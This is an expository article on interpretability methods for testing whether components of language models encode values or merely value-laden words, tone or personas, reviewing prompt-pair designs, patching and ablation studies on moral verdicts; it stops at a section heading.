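# How to tell whether a component inside a language model encodes a value or only value-laden words and tone

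## What it means for a component to encode a value

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It turns the input text into a long series of numerical vectors, which lead to each prediction. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms of these vectors and the computations that produce them. Several research groups have used its methods to look for values. They report neurons, directions and other parts of models that they label benevolence, security or morality, and they show that changing these parts changes what the model writes.

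Such a label can be wrong even when the effect is real. Texts about kindness have their own vocabulary, they tend to be warm, and a model often produces them because someone asked for kindness. In many experiments, a part of the model that responds to any of these will look like the part that responds to kindness. Below, "component" means whatever part a study singles out, whether a neuron, an attention head, a direction or a learned feature.

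In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) describes values as standards that people use to select and evaluate actions, and that they order by importance. The idea applies to a model with little change. A value is a standard by which the model ranks options, so changing the representation of that standard changes what the model chooses. This definition is functional, so a model could rank options by other people's welfare whether or not it has experiences. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of restraint in *Position*, a critique of research on human-like failures in AI. They would define "deception", for instance, by an observable criterion, such as outputs that systematically lower an evaluator's accuracy.

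### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

**Hidden states.** A language model has a vector called the hidden state, or residual stream, at each token after each layer. In a mid-sized model, this vector has a few thousand coordinates. Each layer takes the hidden state as input and adds something to it, and the model computes the next word from the last token's final hidden state.

Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "she" can reflect the nurse mentioned five words before. Neurons are in the other half of the layer, the feed-forward block. Each neuron computes an activation from the hidden state, scales its own fixed vector by that activation, and adds the result to the hidden state.

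A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states that researchers take to stand for one property. To measure how strongly a hidden state expresses the property, they take the dot product of the two vectors. This method is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that models encode human-readable concepts as directions.

A **probe** is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from hidden states, such as whether a text is honest. Its learned weights form their own direction.

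Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its hidden states while it runs. They then compare the output with what the model writes without this addition.

**Sparse autoencoder features.** Single neurons often respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. These vectors are its features. Many features are easier to interpret than neurons, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that features are not the only way to decompose the model's activity.

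### How a value vector is computed

Most value vectors come from a subtraction known as the difference in means. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, give a typical version. They collected 26,334 opening questions from real conversations between people and chatbots and had models answer them. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value. For each answer the researchers averaged the hidden states of one layer over all its tokens, and then they computed

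$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{r \in E} \bar{\mathbf{h}}(r) \; - \; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{r \in U} \bar{\mathbf{h}}(r)$$

Here *E* is the set of responses that express the value, *U* is the set of responses that do not, and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}(r)$ is the averaged hidden state of response *r*.

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) use this in *From Stories to Features*. For each of 1,036 concepts, they had a language model invent a situation and write two stories from it, one showing the concept and one its opposite, so that setting and genre cancel out. They also stress that a concept's direction depends on what the concept is contrasted with. Contrasting honesty with tact, for example, would give a different vector from contrasting it with deception.

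What the sets do not have in common stays in. Suppose, with the linear representation hypothesis, that each averaged hidden state is a sum of contributions from many properties, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}(r) = \sum_j p_j(r)\,\mathbf{u}_j$, where $p_j(r)$ is the amount of property *j* in the response and $\mathbf{u}_j$ its direction. The value vector then becomes

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_j \left(\bar{p}_{j,E} - \bar{p}_{j,U}\right)\mathbf{u}_j$$

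The value is one term in this sum. Warmth, length, topic and favourite words are other terms, each weighted by how much its average differs between the sets. A shortcut (a surface property that varies with the value) contributes to the sum if its average differs between the sets, even if it does not appear in every response.

Han and colleagues' sample answers for achievement show how easily this happens. The answer that expresses the value gives someone who wants a higher salary a brisk numbered list about certifications and negotiation. The answer that doesn't express it consoles someone who wants to stop measuring their worth by productivity. The two answers therefore differ in topic, tone and layout as well as in the value. Much of this difference will average out over thousands of responses, but anything that regularly accompanies achievement, such as talk of careers, will remain.

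*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the wording differs between texts that express security and texts that don't. The researchers asked GPT-4o for both kinds of text and listed the 25 most frequent content words in each. Twenty-two of the 25 were unique to their list, and those on the security list included "online", "digital" and "financial", so a vector from these texts would partly represent computers and money. The researchers then had GPT-4o turn each positive text into a negative one with the same scenario and sentence structure, which cut the unique words to eight. These still included "safe" and "secure", which are hard to avoid when writing about security at length. Some of the computing sense also remained. When the researchers decoded the new vector into the tokens it makes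 more likely, the top ten still included "Installing".

Tone can get into a steering vector in the same way. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) describes difference-in-means vectors as mixtures of several semantic and stylistic concepts, and cites an earlier finding that a "happiness" vector can make a model comply with harmful requests.

Scherbakov and colleagues tested how much carefully matched vectors depend on vocabulary. For ten concepts in the model Qwen3-8B, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side of their stories and computed the vectors again. They compared the old and new vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was lowest for "utilitarian push", at 0.78, followed by universalism at 0.91, and the other eight concepts scored between 0.94 and 0.98.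 So a short list of distinctive words does not make up most of these vectors. However, the test leaves synonyms and tone in place, and steering at the highest strength raised the share of concept-associated words in the model's responses from 1.87% to 3.99%.

A direction can also be lexical by design. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) presents vectors built to make a model complete a sentence with one chosen word, such as "moral". Adding such a vector produces fluent text containing the word. Someone who didn't know how the "moral" vector was made, and saw moral talk appear whenever it was added, might well call it a morality direction.

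### A worked example

Consider a hypothetical model whose hidden state has only three coordinates. The first measures how far a response puts another person's welfare above the speaker's convenience, the second measures how warm the wording is, and the third measures how much the response talks about family. In a real model, the coordinates are not labeled. A researcher collects two responses that express benevolence and two that do not.

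| Response | Welfare of others | Warmth | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, expresses benevolence | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B, expresses benevolence | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C, does not | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| D, does not | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of C and D | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Value vector (difference)** | **2** | **3** | **0** |

The "benevolence" vector is now (2, 3, 0). Its family entry is zero because family comes up equally in both sets, and its largest entry is warmth. Suppose a new response that refuses to help, tenderly and apologetically, has hidden state (0, 5, 4), and another that curtly offers help has hidden state (2, 0, 4). The refusal scores 0×2 + 5×3 + 4×0 = 15 on the vector, while the offer scores only 2×2 + 0×3 + 4×0 = 4.

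Steering would not expose the mistake. Adding the vector to D gives (2, 5, 3), exactly the hidden state of B, so the intervention seems to have turned an indifferent response into a benevolent one. But if the model's later layers use only the warmth coordinate, the model will write the same refusal in kinder words. The researcher can fix the vector by rewriting C and D as warm refusals with an average warmth of 4, which changes it to (2, 0, 0). The curt offer then still scores 4, and the tender refusal scores 0.

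### Where the labels come from

Most studies borrow their list of values from psychology, and most often from Schwartz, whose theory distinguishes ten basic values in four groups:

- *Openness to change*: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge) and hedonism (pleasure for oneself), which also borders on self-enhancement.
- *Self-enhancement*: achievement (personal success by social standards) and power (status, and control over people and resources).
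- *Conservation*: security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms) and tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion).
- *Self-transcendence*: benevolence (the welfare of people one is often in contact with) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature).

The theory arranges the ten on a circle, with compatible values close together and opposed ones far apart.

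*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) sets out a theory of moral intuitions rather than life goals. The best-known form of the theory has five sets of concerns that people moralise: care and harm, fairness and reciprocity, loyalty to the group, respect for authority, and purity or sanctity.

Both theories describe human beings. A researcher who sorts texts into ten categories and subtracts averages will get ten vectors, whether or not the model has ten corresponding standards. The theories also define their terms more narrowly than everyday language does. Schwartz's benevolence concerns people close to the agent. But the "benevolence" vector of Jin and colleagues, decoded near the output of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mostly promotes forms of the word "volunteer", and volunteers commonly help strangers.

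### Rival readings of a "benevolence" component

That vector may represent a standard the model uses to rank options, as its label suggests. It may equally represent the topic of volunteering, or the word itself. At least six interpretations of such a component are worth testing.

*A standard used in choosing.* The component makes options that help others rank higher.

A component may encode only an understanding of a value. A model needs some representation of benevolence to summarise a charity's annual report or to write a convincing miser. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons tied to Schwartz's values. They warn that multiple-choice and yes/no questions mostly reveal what a model understands about values and little about its own orientation.

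In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) use the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The prompt concerns a moral matter, calls for a judgment of conduct, and contains the word "morally", so a component that changes the answer could be responding to any of the three. Most of the sparse autoencoder features they located responded to the cue word "morally".

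*A register.* Benevolent text is usually gentle, and the component may track gentleness.

The component may stand for a whole *persona*, the helpful assistant that chatbots speak as by default. Gupta and colleagues met this problem in related research when they ran deception probes on text that contained no deception, including sarcasm and the sincere errors of a "medieval peasant". The probes often flagged this text as deceptive.

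A value vector computed from prompted answers partly encodes compliance with instructions. Han and colleagues computed each value vector twice, once from answers given without any instruction and once from answers given under a prompt to prioritise the value. The difference between the two vectors was similar in direction across all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.476, whereas unrelated directions in so large a space would have a cosine near zero. Adding the average difference also made models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation more closely.

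The readings predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing at a time. In the table below, the first three changes concern how strongly the component responds, and the last two concern what the model does. The model's choice could be between driving a neighbour to hospital and keeping a restaurant booking, with both options described in neutral language.

| Reading | Cue word removed | Text paraphrased in another tone, cue word kept | Persona changed | Component removed | Task becomes a choice |
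|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard used in choosing | Response stays | Response stays | Response changes only as far as the model's choices do | Choices tilt away from helping | Strengthening the component favours the drive to hospital |
| Understanding of the topic | Response stays | Response stays | Response stays | The model recognises and describes benevolence less well | The component is active but favours neither option |
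| Cue word | Response collapses | Response stays | Response stays while the word is there | Only answers to prompts with the word change | No effect, because neither option contains the word |
| Register | Response stays | Response changes with the tone | Response changes if the new character speaks differently | Answers turn colder, advice stays the same | The same option wins, in different words |
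| Persona | Response stays | Response stays while the character is recognisable | Response falls, even if the new character is just as kind | Several traits of the character weaken together | Choices shift along with the character's other traits |
| Compliance | Response stays while the instruction does | Response stays | Response follows the instruction, whoever speaks | The model follows unrelated instructions less well too | The instructed option wins, including a selfish one |

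Some cells in the table separate the readings less cleanly than they seem to. A model that can no longer recognise who would benefit from an action cannot choose by that benefit, so removing only understanding may also change the model's choices. How the choices change should help tell the two apart, since losing understanding should make them erratic, while losing a standard should shift them towards the selfish option. Persona is even harder to separate from value, because a character may have standards of its own, and a value that belongs to the assistant persona still guides choices for as long as the model speaks as the assistant. A component can also be a mixture, as the warm vector in the worked example was, and then several rows will each be partly right.

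### Present, used, chosen by

"The model encodes benevolence" can express three claims of rising strength.

**The information is present.** Something in the hidden state varies with benevolence, so a probe can read benevolence from it. This is a modest claim. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the meanings of "representation" across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy, notes that in this permissive sense a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The paper separates this from two stricter senses, in which the information is in a form the system could use, or the system does use it.

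**The model uses the information.** According to the neuroscience paper *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), calling decodable brain activity a representation also implies that other regions read it out and that it ends up affecting behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode linguistic properties their training task did not require, and that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the information matters to the model's behaviour. To support the claim that a model uses the information, researchers have to remove or change it and check that the output changes. The best direction for detecting a value may not be the best one for steering the model. In the experiments of Han and colleagues, probes detected value expression with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.95 out of 1. Yet on Qwen2.5-7B, steering with a probe's weights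 raised scores on a six-point values questionnaire by 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for the difference-in-means vector.

**The model uses the value to choose.** To encode benevolence in this sense, a component must rank options by how much they help others. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, since an intervention can prove that a component matters without showing what it does. They advise researchers to state in advance what the component is thought to do, and to derive from that what an intervention should change and what it should leave the same. For benevolence, weakening the component should make the model less likely to choose the drive to hospital over the restaurant booking, however the options are worded, and should not affect its choice between two equally harmless paint colours.

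The steering results of Han and colleagues show how much the last two claims can differ. On a set of dilemmas, GPT-4o-mini compared each steered answer with the unsteered one and picked the one that expressed the target value more strongly, with instructions to look beyond surface keywords. It tended to pick the steered answer, so the vectors affect what the model writes. But when the target value is benevolence, a steered answer could be picked for recommending the same action with more evident concern, so the comparison doesn't show whether the recommended action changed.

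## Writing prompt pairs that separate moral content from moral words

The first check is to write prompts that differ in only one property, because most of the rival readings of a value component predict different responses to such a change. Liga and colleagues built a set of these prompts for moral judgment and ran it on 14 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Seven are base models, trained only to predict text, and seven are their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers wanted to know whether the models' attention heads and features respond to the moral subject of a prompt like the one about stealing medicine, to its call for a verdict on conduct, or to its cue word.

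Moral prompts alone cannot show whether a component responds to moral content or only to moral words. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave the model 54 moral prompts and recorded which neurons an automated interpretability tool picked out, along with the tool's description of each. About 5% of the listed neurons had a description related to ethics. On trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person for five, the highest-ranked of these neurons typically came third by activation. Such a neuron may take part in moral reasoning or may only respond to the prompt's wording, and the study lists both among the explanations that its design cannot separate.

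### Choosing what to compare moral prompts with

Researchers usually look for moral components by comparing moral prompts with neutral ones, but these differ in much more than morality. A moral prompt usually describes someone doing something good or bad, and the subject is often upsetting. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones. The six probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts under the same procedure, so the method alone does not explain what the moral directions share. The shared part could still represent emotional charge, which the paper says it did not control for.

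A comparison set is better if its non-moral prompts also call for a judgment, as the moral ones do. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied models of up to 70 billion parameters and contrasted moral violations with breaches of social convention written in the same format. Liga and colleagues used four kinds of non-moral norm and added descriptive pairs that don't involve judging anyone's conduct.

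| Category | The two versions differ in | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Normative: prudential | The agent's own interests | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Normative: etiquette | Manners and convention | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
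| Normative: aesthetic | How well someone designs, makes or performs something | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Normative: epistemic | The quality of reasoning or evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | How good a thing or situation is | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

Moral pairs are also normative, but "normative" here refers only to the four non-moral kinds. A component that responds to moral content should matter more for the crying child than for any other example. One that responds to normative judgment in general should matter as much for the host and the hedges as for the child, and less for the harvest. One that responds to the cue word should matter equally in every category, and its effect should disappear when the word is removed.

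Another approach is to choose words that carry little moral charge. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) first used pairs of sentences that differ in one charged word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A classifier using only word counts told these apart with 86% accuracy. The paper therefore adds 200 pairs in which the verb stays the same and a milder word determines the moral difference, as when someone lies to her parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" her brother. These pairs use four types of construction. A probe trained on three types and tested on the fourth, which shares almost none of the deciding words, was 84.8% accurate, compared with 59.8% for word counts.

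The probe's information is therefore not tied to particular words. But "protect" is a more pleasant word than "humiliate", and a hidden state, unlike a word count, can represent that pleasantness in words the probe has never seen. A probe that detected only a general sense of good and bad would pass this test. The normative pairs address this problem more directly because their versions also differ in good and bad, and only the standard for judging them is different.

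### Keeping the form the same

The comparison works only if the categories match in everything except content. In Liga and colleagues' set, the two versions of a pair differ in one to three tokens, and the moral and normative pairs use the same four sentence templates in similar proportions. No phrase contains a word that the researchers count as an answer.

These rules address problems with an earlier set of pairs. In that set, the two versions of a normative pair differed by 7.7 tokens on average, compared with 4.2 for a moral pair, so a component could change more on the normative pairs simply because more of the text had changed. In about a third of the earlier moral pairs, the two versions also had different numbers of tokens, so copying a head's output from one version to the other put it at the wrong positions. This made the pairs seem to fall into two types according to how information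 reached the heads, but in all 665 cases the type depended only on whether the worse version had more tokens. The two versions of each new pair have equal token counts in every model.

Every phrase then appears in two main frames:

- *With the cue*: two fixed sentences, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad, and then the phrase followed by "is morally".
- *Without the cue*: the same two sentences, and then the phrase followed by "is".

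A model that reads only "Comforting a crying child at the playground is" could continue in many ways, so the opening sentences make an evaluative next word more likely. In Llama-3.2-1B, they raised the probability of such a word from 2–16% to 31–63%. A third frame, used as a secondary check, has "is morally" but no opening sentences.

The researchers score each version by adding up the model's next-word probabilities for 14 positive words ("acceptable", "right", "good") and subtracting those for 14 negative ones ("unacceptable", "wrong", "bad"). The pair's gap is the better version's score minus the worse version's. If comforting the child scored 0.5 and mocking it scored −0.3, the gap would be 0.8. A pair counts for a given model only if its gap is at least 0.02, since otherwise there is no preference to explain.

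Adding the cue "morally" to the prompt widened the differences between the three types of pair. With the cue, the median gap was 1.00 for moral pairs, 0.69 for normative pairs and 0.37 for descriptive ones. Without it, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.64. The word "morally" fits a crying child better than it fits a hedge, so an apparent preference for moral content that shows up only with the cue may come from this fit. The frame without the cue is needed to check whether it does.

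### Blind ratings and a plan fixed in advance

A language model, Claude Fable, drafted the candidate pairs, and what it labels as moral could differ from what a person would. Five people rated 242 of the pairs without knowing the intended categories or what the study expected to find. For each pair, they chose the better version and said whether it involved judging anyone's action, choice or work. If it did, they rated how much each of the five standards applied to the difference, from 0 to 3, so one pair could score high on several.

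A pair stayed in the set if at least four of the five raters chose the version intended as better and at least four identified the intended class of standard. The median moral rating also had to be at least 2 for a moral pair and at most 1 for any other. This left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 normative and 40 descriptive. The mean moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the normative pairs, and all five raters gave 61 of the normative pairs a zero. In most of the 15 rejected pairs, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one.

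Before running any model on the new pairs, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses, the frames and answer words, the heads and features they would test, and how they would interpret each possible result. They ran the models on all 282 candidate pairs, regardless of how the raters might judge them, and looked at no results until the list of retained pairs was final, so they could not have dropped a pair because of its result.

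The plan also set a criterion for finding no difference. The main measure is a ratio that equals 1 if a set of heads plays the same part in moral and normative verdicts. A confidence interval entirely above 1.5 would mean a strong moral preference, and one entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 would mean no meaningful specificity. Without the second rule, the researchers could always have attributed a ratio near 1 to too little data. The plan covers the main tests of heads and features. Most of the later experiments, including removing heads and working with directions, were exploratory, though the researchers wrote down how they would interpret the results before running them.

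### Why almost every head looked moral

To measure what a head contributes, Liga and colleagues ran the worse version of a pair but replaced the output of one head with its output on the better version (this is patching). The effect of head *h* on pair *i* is the resulting change in the score *S*:

$$e_{ih} = S_i(\text{worse, with } h \text{ copied from better}) - S_i(\text{worse})$$

They repeated this for each head in turn. The first search used 73 earlier moral pairs that ended in "is morally" and 32 control pairs on topics such as the weather that ended in "is typically" or a similar phrase.

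A larger average effect on moral pairs than on controls is weak evidence that a particular head is specialized for moral content, because nearly all heads showed this difference. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of 512 heads did. Effects were larger on the moral pairs by an average factor of 1.5 to 2.3 in most base models and 16 in Qwen2.5-3B.

Dividing each effect by the sum over all heads removes this common factor:

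$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

Suppose a model had three heads, with effects of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 on a control pair and 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02 on a moral pair. All three would count as moral under the raw test, because each head's effect is twice as large on the moral pair. But their shares of the total effect are the same on both pairs: a half, a quarter and a quarter.

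The common factor was unrelated to moral content. In a pilot on Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers replaced the weather-like controls with 81 normative pairs that ended in "is morally" and had the same answer words as the moral pairs. The average raw effect on the moral pairs was 2.25 times as large as on the original controls, but only 1.03 times as large as on the new ones. The original controls differed from the moral pairs in their frame, their answer words and their descriptive content, and the pilot cannot show which of these differences produced the higher ratio. Any study that compares "Stealing is morally" with "The weather is typically" risks the same inflation.

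In 11 of the 14 models, the head that stood out most in the raw test still had the largest difference between moral and control pairs when measured by shares. Its share was 1.9 to 6.7 times as large on the moral pairs. The new pairs were needed to test whether these heads were responding to morality.

### Heads chosen on moral pairs will favour moral pairs

The researchers used the 73 earlier pairs to choose each model's "located heads", the ten with the largest raw difference. Some of these heads will have ranked high partly because those particular pairs happened to suit them, so testing them on the same pairs would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers therefore tested them on 227 new pairs that had played no part in the selection.

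A second kind of bias remains even with separate pairs. Heads divide the work a little differently for any two categories of text. In the pilot, 210 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger share on moral pairs than on normative pairs, and others had a smaller one. If a researcher picks the heads with the largest shares on moral pairs, those heads will probably also do somewhat better on fresh moral pairs than on fresh normative ones. The same would happen with pairs about gardening and pairs about cooking.

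Liga and colleagues measured this bias by running the selection in both directions. They chose ten heads on a random half of the new moral pairs and compared the heads' shares on the other half with their shares on normative pairs. Then they swapped the two kinds of pairs, choosing ten heads on half of the normative pairs and testing whether their shares were larger on normative pairs. The results would point to something special about morality only if the first set's advantage on moral pairs exceeded the second set's advantage on normative pairs.

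| Frame | Heads chosen on moral pairs: moral share ÷ normative share | Heads chosen on normative pairs: normative share ÷ moral share |
|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Without the cue | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| "Is morally" without the opening sentences | 1.18 | 0.93 |

With the cue, neither set of heads favours its own category by more than a few per cent. The last row seems to show a small moral preference, but the row above it shows one of similar size in the opposite direction. The pattern therefore depends on the frame and gives no general reason to think that moral pairs have their own heads.

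### The located heads serve every kind of verdict

On the new pairs with the cue, the located heads had the same share for moral as for normative verdicts. The ratio of the moral share to the normative share, pooled over the 14 models, was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the cue, the moral share was slightly smaller, with a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals fall within the range defined in the plan as no meaningful specificity. Choosing the heads in other ways, including taking the ten with the largest shares, gave similar results.

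The third frame gave a ratio of 1.12, again a slight lean towards moral pairs. But when the researchers replaced "morally" with "socially", the ratio was still 1.08, so most of the lean does not depend on a moral word.

The located heads do more than detect the cue. Without it, their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads. At the last token, a median of 28% of their attention went to "is morally", compared with 15% for the average head, but they also attended more than average to the words that differed between the two versions. They divided their attention in nearly the same way on moral and normative pairs.

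The remaining reading, normative judgment, proved too narrow. The located heads accounted for about a fifth more of the effect on normative pairs than on descriptive ones, but the descriptive pairs were all about things, so the gap might have reflected the presence of a person rather than a role in judging conduct. To test this, the researchers wrote 66 more pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a village raffle, and kept 58 of them. Without the cue, the heads' share of the effect on these pairs equalled their share on normative pairs, so the extra fifth came from the presence of a person. With the cue, their share on the new pairs was about halfway between their shares on the other two kinds. Language models, which had agreed well with the human raters on the main set, checked the labels of the new pairs.

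### Why removing them still weakens moral verdicts

Patching shows that a head can change an answer, but the model might not need that head. To test this, Liga and colleagues replaced the located heads' outputs with their average over all prompts. With the cue, the gap on moral pairs shrank by a median of 23%, compared with about 1% for random sets of ten heads. On normative pairs it shrank by 28%. In two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2B, replacing any ten heads this way could destroy the gap, so we can learn little from this test about the located heads in those models.

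The effect was even larger on text from another source. The researchers took 200 acceptable scenarios, such as training a dog to shake hands, and 200 unacceptable ones, such as smothering a baby, from the ETHICS benchmark, a collection of everyday situations with moral labels. Removing the located heads reduced the difference in average score between the two groups by 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%. The models still ranked most acceptable scenarios above most unacceptable ones, so the removal weakened their verdicts more than it made them wrong.

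The heads are part of a general route from a description to a verdict, used for both moral verdicts and verdicts about manners. The normative pairs show that removing the heads damages both kinds of verdict equally. The last experiment could not show this because all 400 of its scenarios are moral. It found that removing these heads damages moral verdicts on unfamiliar text more than removing random heads does, and a researcher who had run only that experiment could easily have concluded that the heads were specifically moral.

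A steering experiment supports this account. The researchers computed an approval direction by subtracting the mean activation for the unacceptable versions of pairs from the mean for the acceptable versions. Adding this direction at three quarters of the model's depth made verdicts more favourable for moral, normative and descriptive pairs in all 14 models. Directions computed from moral pairs alone and from normative pairs alone had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94. Either would steer moral verdicts, and a study without normative pairs could easily label the direction from moral pairs "morality".

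### Swapping the frames

Sparse autoencoder features need the same care. Liga and colleagues searched 14 autoencoders, covering seven of the models, for features that changed more between the two versions of a moral pair than between those of a neutral pair. Each autoencoder had between 37 and 222 such features. They found far fewer when they compared moral pairs with normative pairs instead. This suggests that most of the first group represent normative judgment, which moral and normative pairs share and neutral pairs lack.

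But the moral and normative prompts also shared the ending "is morally", while most neutral prompts ended in "is typically". So the researchers swapped the endings and measured the average activation of the 91 features located with one autoencoder for Llama-3.2-1B on each combination of prompt type and ending.

| Content of the prompt | Ending with "morally" | Ending with "typically" or a similar neutral phrase |
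|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The features respond mainly to the word "morally". In the original prompts, their activation was 0.150 on moral content and 0.001 on neutral content, but those prompts differed in both content and ending. Adding "morally" without changing the content raises the activation by 0.143 for moral content and 0.095 for neutral content. Changing neutral content to moral content raises it by 0.054 when the prompt ends in "morally" and by 0.006 when it doesn't. Content therefore makes some difference once the word is there, but normative prompts ending in "morally" had an activation of 0.108, close to that of neutral prompts with the same ending.

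The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 autoencoders. With the cue, the located features were 70 to 99% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones, so "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated them almost as much as a prompt about cruelty. Without the cue, their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its level with the cue.

The features responded less strongly to other sentence endings. In the ten autoencoders from layer 7 onwards, "ethically" gave a median of 79% of the activation that "morally" gave, "socially" 50% and "logically" 31%. Opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" and ending it with "is" gave 18%, barely more than the 16% without any cue. The features therefore mostly reflect the word at the position where the researchers measured them. Token injection extends this test by inserting the words that most activate a feature into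 unrelated text.

The features the search found depended on the comparison set. Those found using normative pairs activated more strongly on moral content. In 11 autoencoders, their activation on descriptive phrases was 9 to 40% of their activation on moral ones. But in nearly all cases, removing these features had no measurable effect on verdicts.

The number of features that distinguish moral from normative pairs is also easy to overrate, because any two groups of prompts will differ in some features. For comparison, the researchers split the normative pairs into two groups, such as prudential and etiquette versus aesthetic and epistemic, and counted the features that distinguished them. With the cue, the moral–normative contrast produced more features than any such split in 12 of 14 autoencoders, but without the cue it did so in only three. This may partly reflect how well the cue fits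 the moral pairs, since etiquette pairs stood apart from the other norms in five autoencoders when the prompt ended in "socially" but in none when it ended in "morally".

The models may still have moral features that the autoencoders missed. The autoencoders reproduced each hidden state fairly well but missed most of the small difference between the two versions of a pair.

### What is specific to moral pairs

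The models do distinguish moral matters from others. The researchers showed them five example sentences, then asked them to complete prompts such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is a matter of". For 81 to 92% of the prompts, the models gave the highest probability to the standard that the human raters had chosen, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier could also identify the standard from what the located heads add to the hidden state, with a median accuracy of 83%. It did equally well with random heads, so this information is widely available and does not distinguish the located heads.

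To see whether the information affects verdicts, Liga and colleagues used a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates from an intermediate hidden state which words the model is on course to produce. In the eight models of up to 3 billion parameters, they used the lens to find a direction that distinguishes moral words from words for the other standards. Without the cue, removing this direction or swapping it for another standard's reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. The gap on normative pairs shrank about half as much or not at all, and the gap on descriptive pairs barely changed. Selection cannot explain the effect, because the direction comes from the category words and not from the test pairs. This is the best evidence in the study for a component specific to morality, though the component accounts for a small part of the verdict.

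Removing a few hundred neurons also lowered moral gaps specifically, by 5 to 9%, in four Llama models. However, the main pairs are a weak test here because the moral and prudential ones differ in topic as well as in standard. The researchers therefore wrote "twins", two pairs with the same scenario in which only the person at risk changes, such as driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" or "your own seatbelt". In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the neurons lowered the gap by 5.9% for the moral twins and 5.4% for the prudential ones. The neurons seem to respond more to situations that often come up in moral text, like dangerous driving, than to who is at risk.

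The information about the standard did better on this test. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral twin from the hidden state about 90% of the time. The models' verdicts also sometimes reflected the difference. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and frame, the gap was larger when the risk fell on someone else, and it was not significantly smaller in any of the others.

### From verdicts to choices

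These results hold for models of up to 14 billion parameters completing short English phrases. The instruction-tuned models received raw text without the chat format, so they did not answer as the assistant users talk to. Yu and colleagues' comparison with social conventions includes larger models, but it examines directions and features, not whether particular heads are used equally for moral and other verdicts.

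A more important limit is that the score measures the model's verdicts rather than its choices. A model can call an action wrong and still recommend it, and a value, in the working sense of a standard for ranking options, should affect what the model picks. Liga and colleagues tested choices by presenting the two versions of a pair as options A and B, followed by "I choose Option", and comparing the model's preference for the two letters. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward one letter.

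The models chose the better version in a median of 90% of pairs. Removing the located heads weakened this preference by 24% on moral pairs and 21% on normative pairs, compared with 5% and 7% for random heads. But on moral pairs, removing the located heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models, and in two instruction-tuned models the preference grew stronger. As a control, the models were also asked which option contained a given word. In Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, removing the heads also wiped out their ability to answer this question, so the damage to their choices need not involve evaluation.

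## Checking what a probe has learned to read

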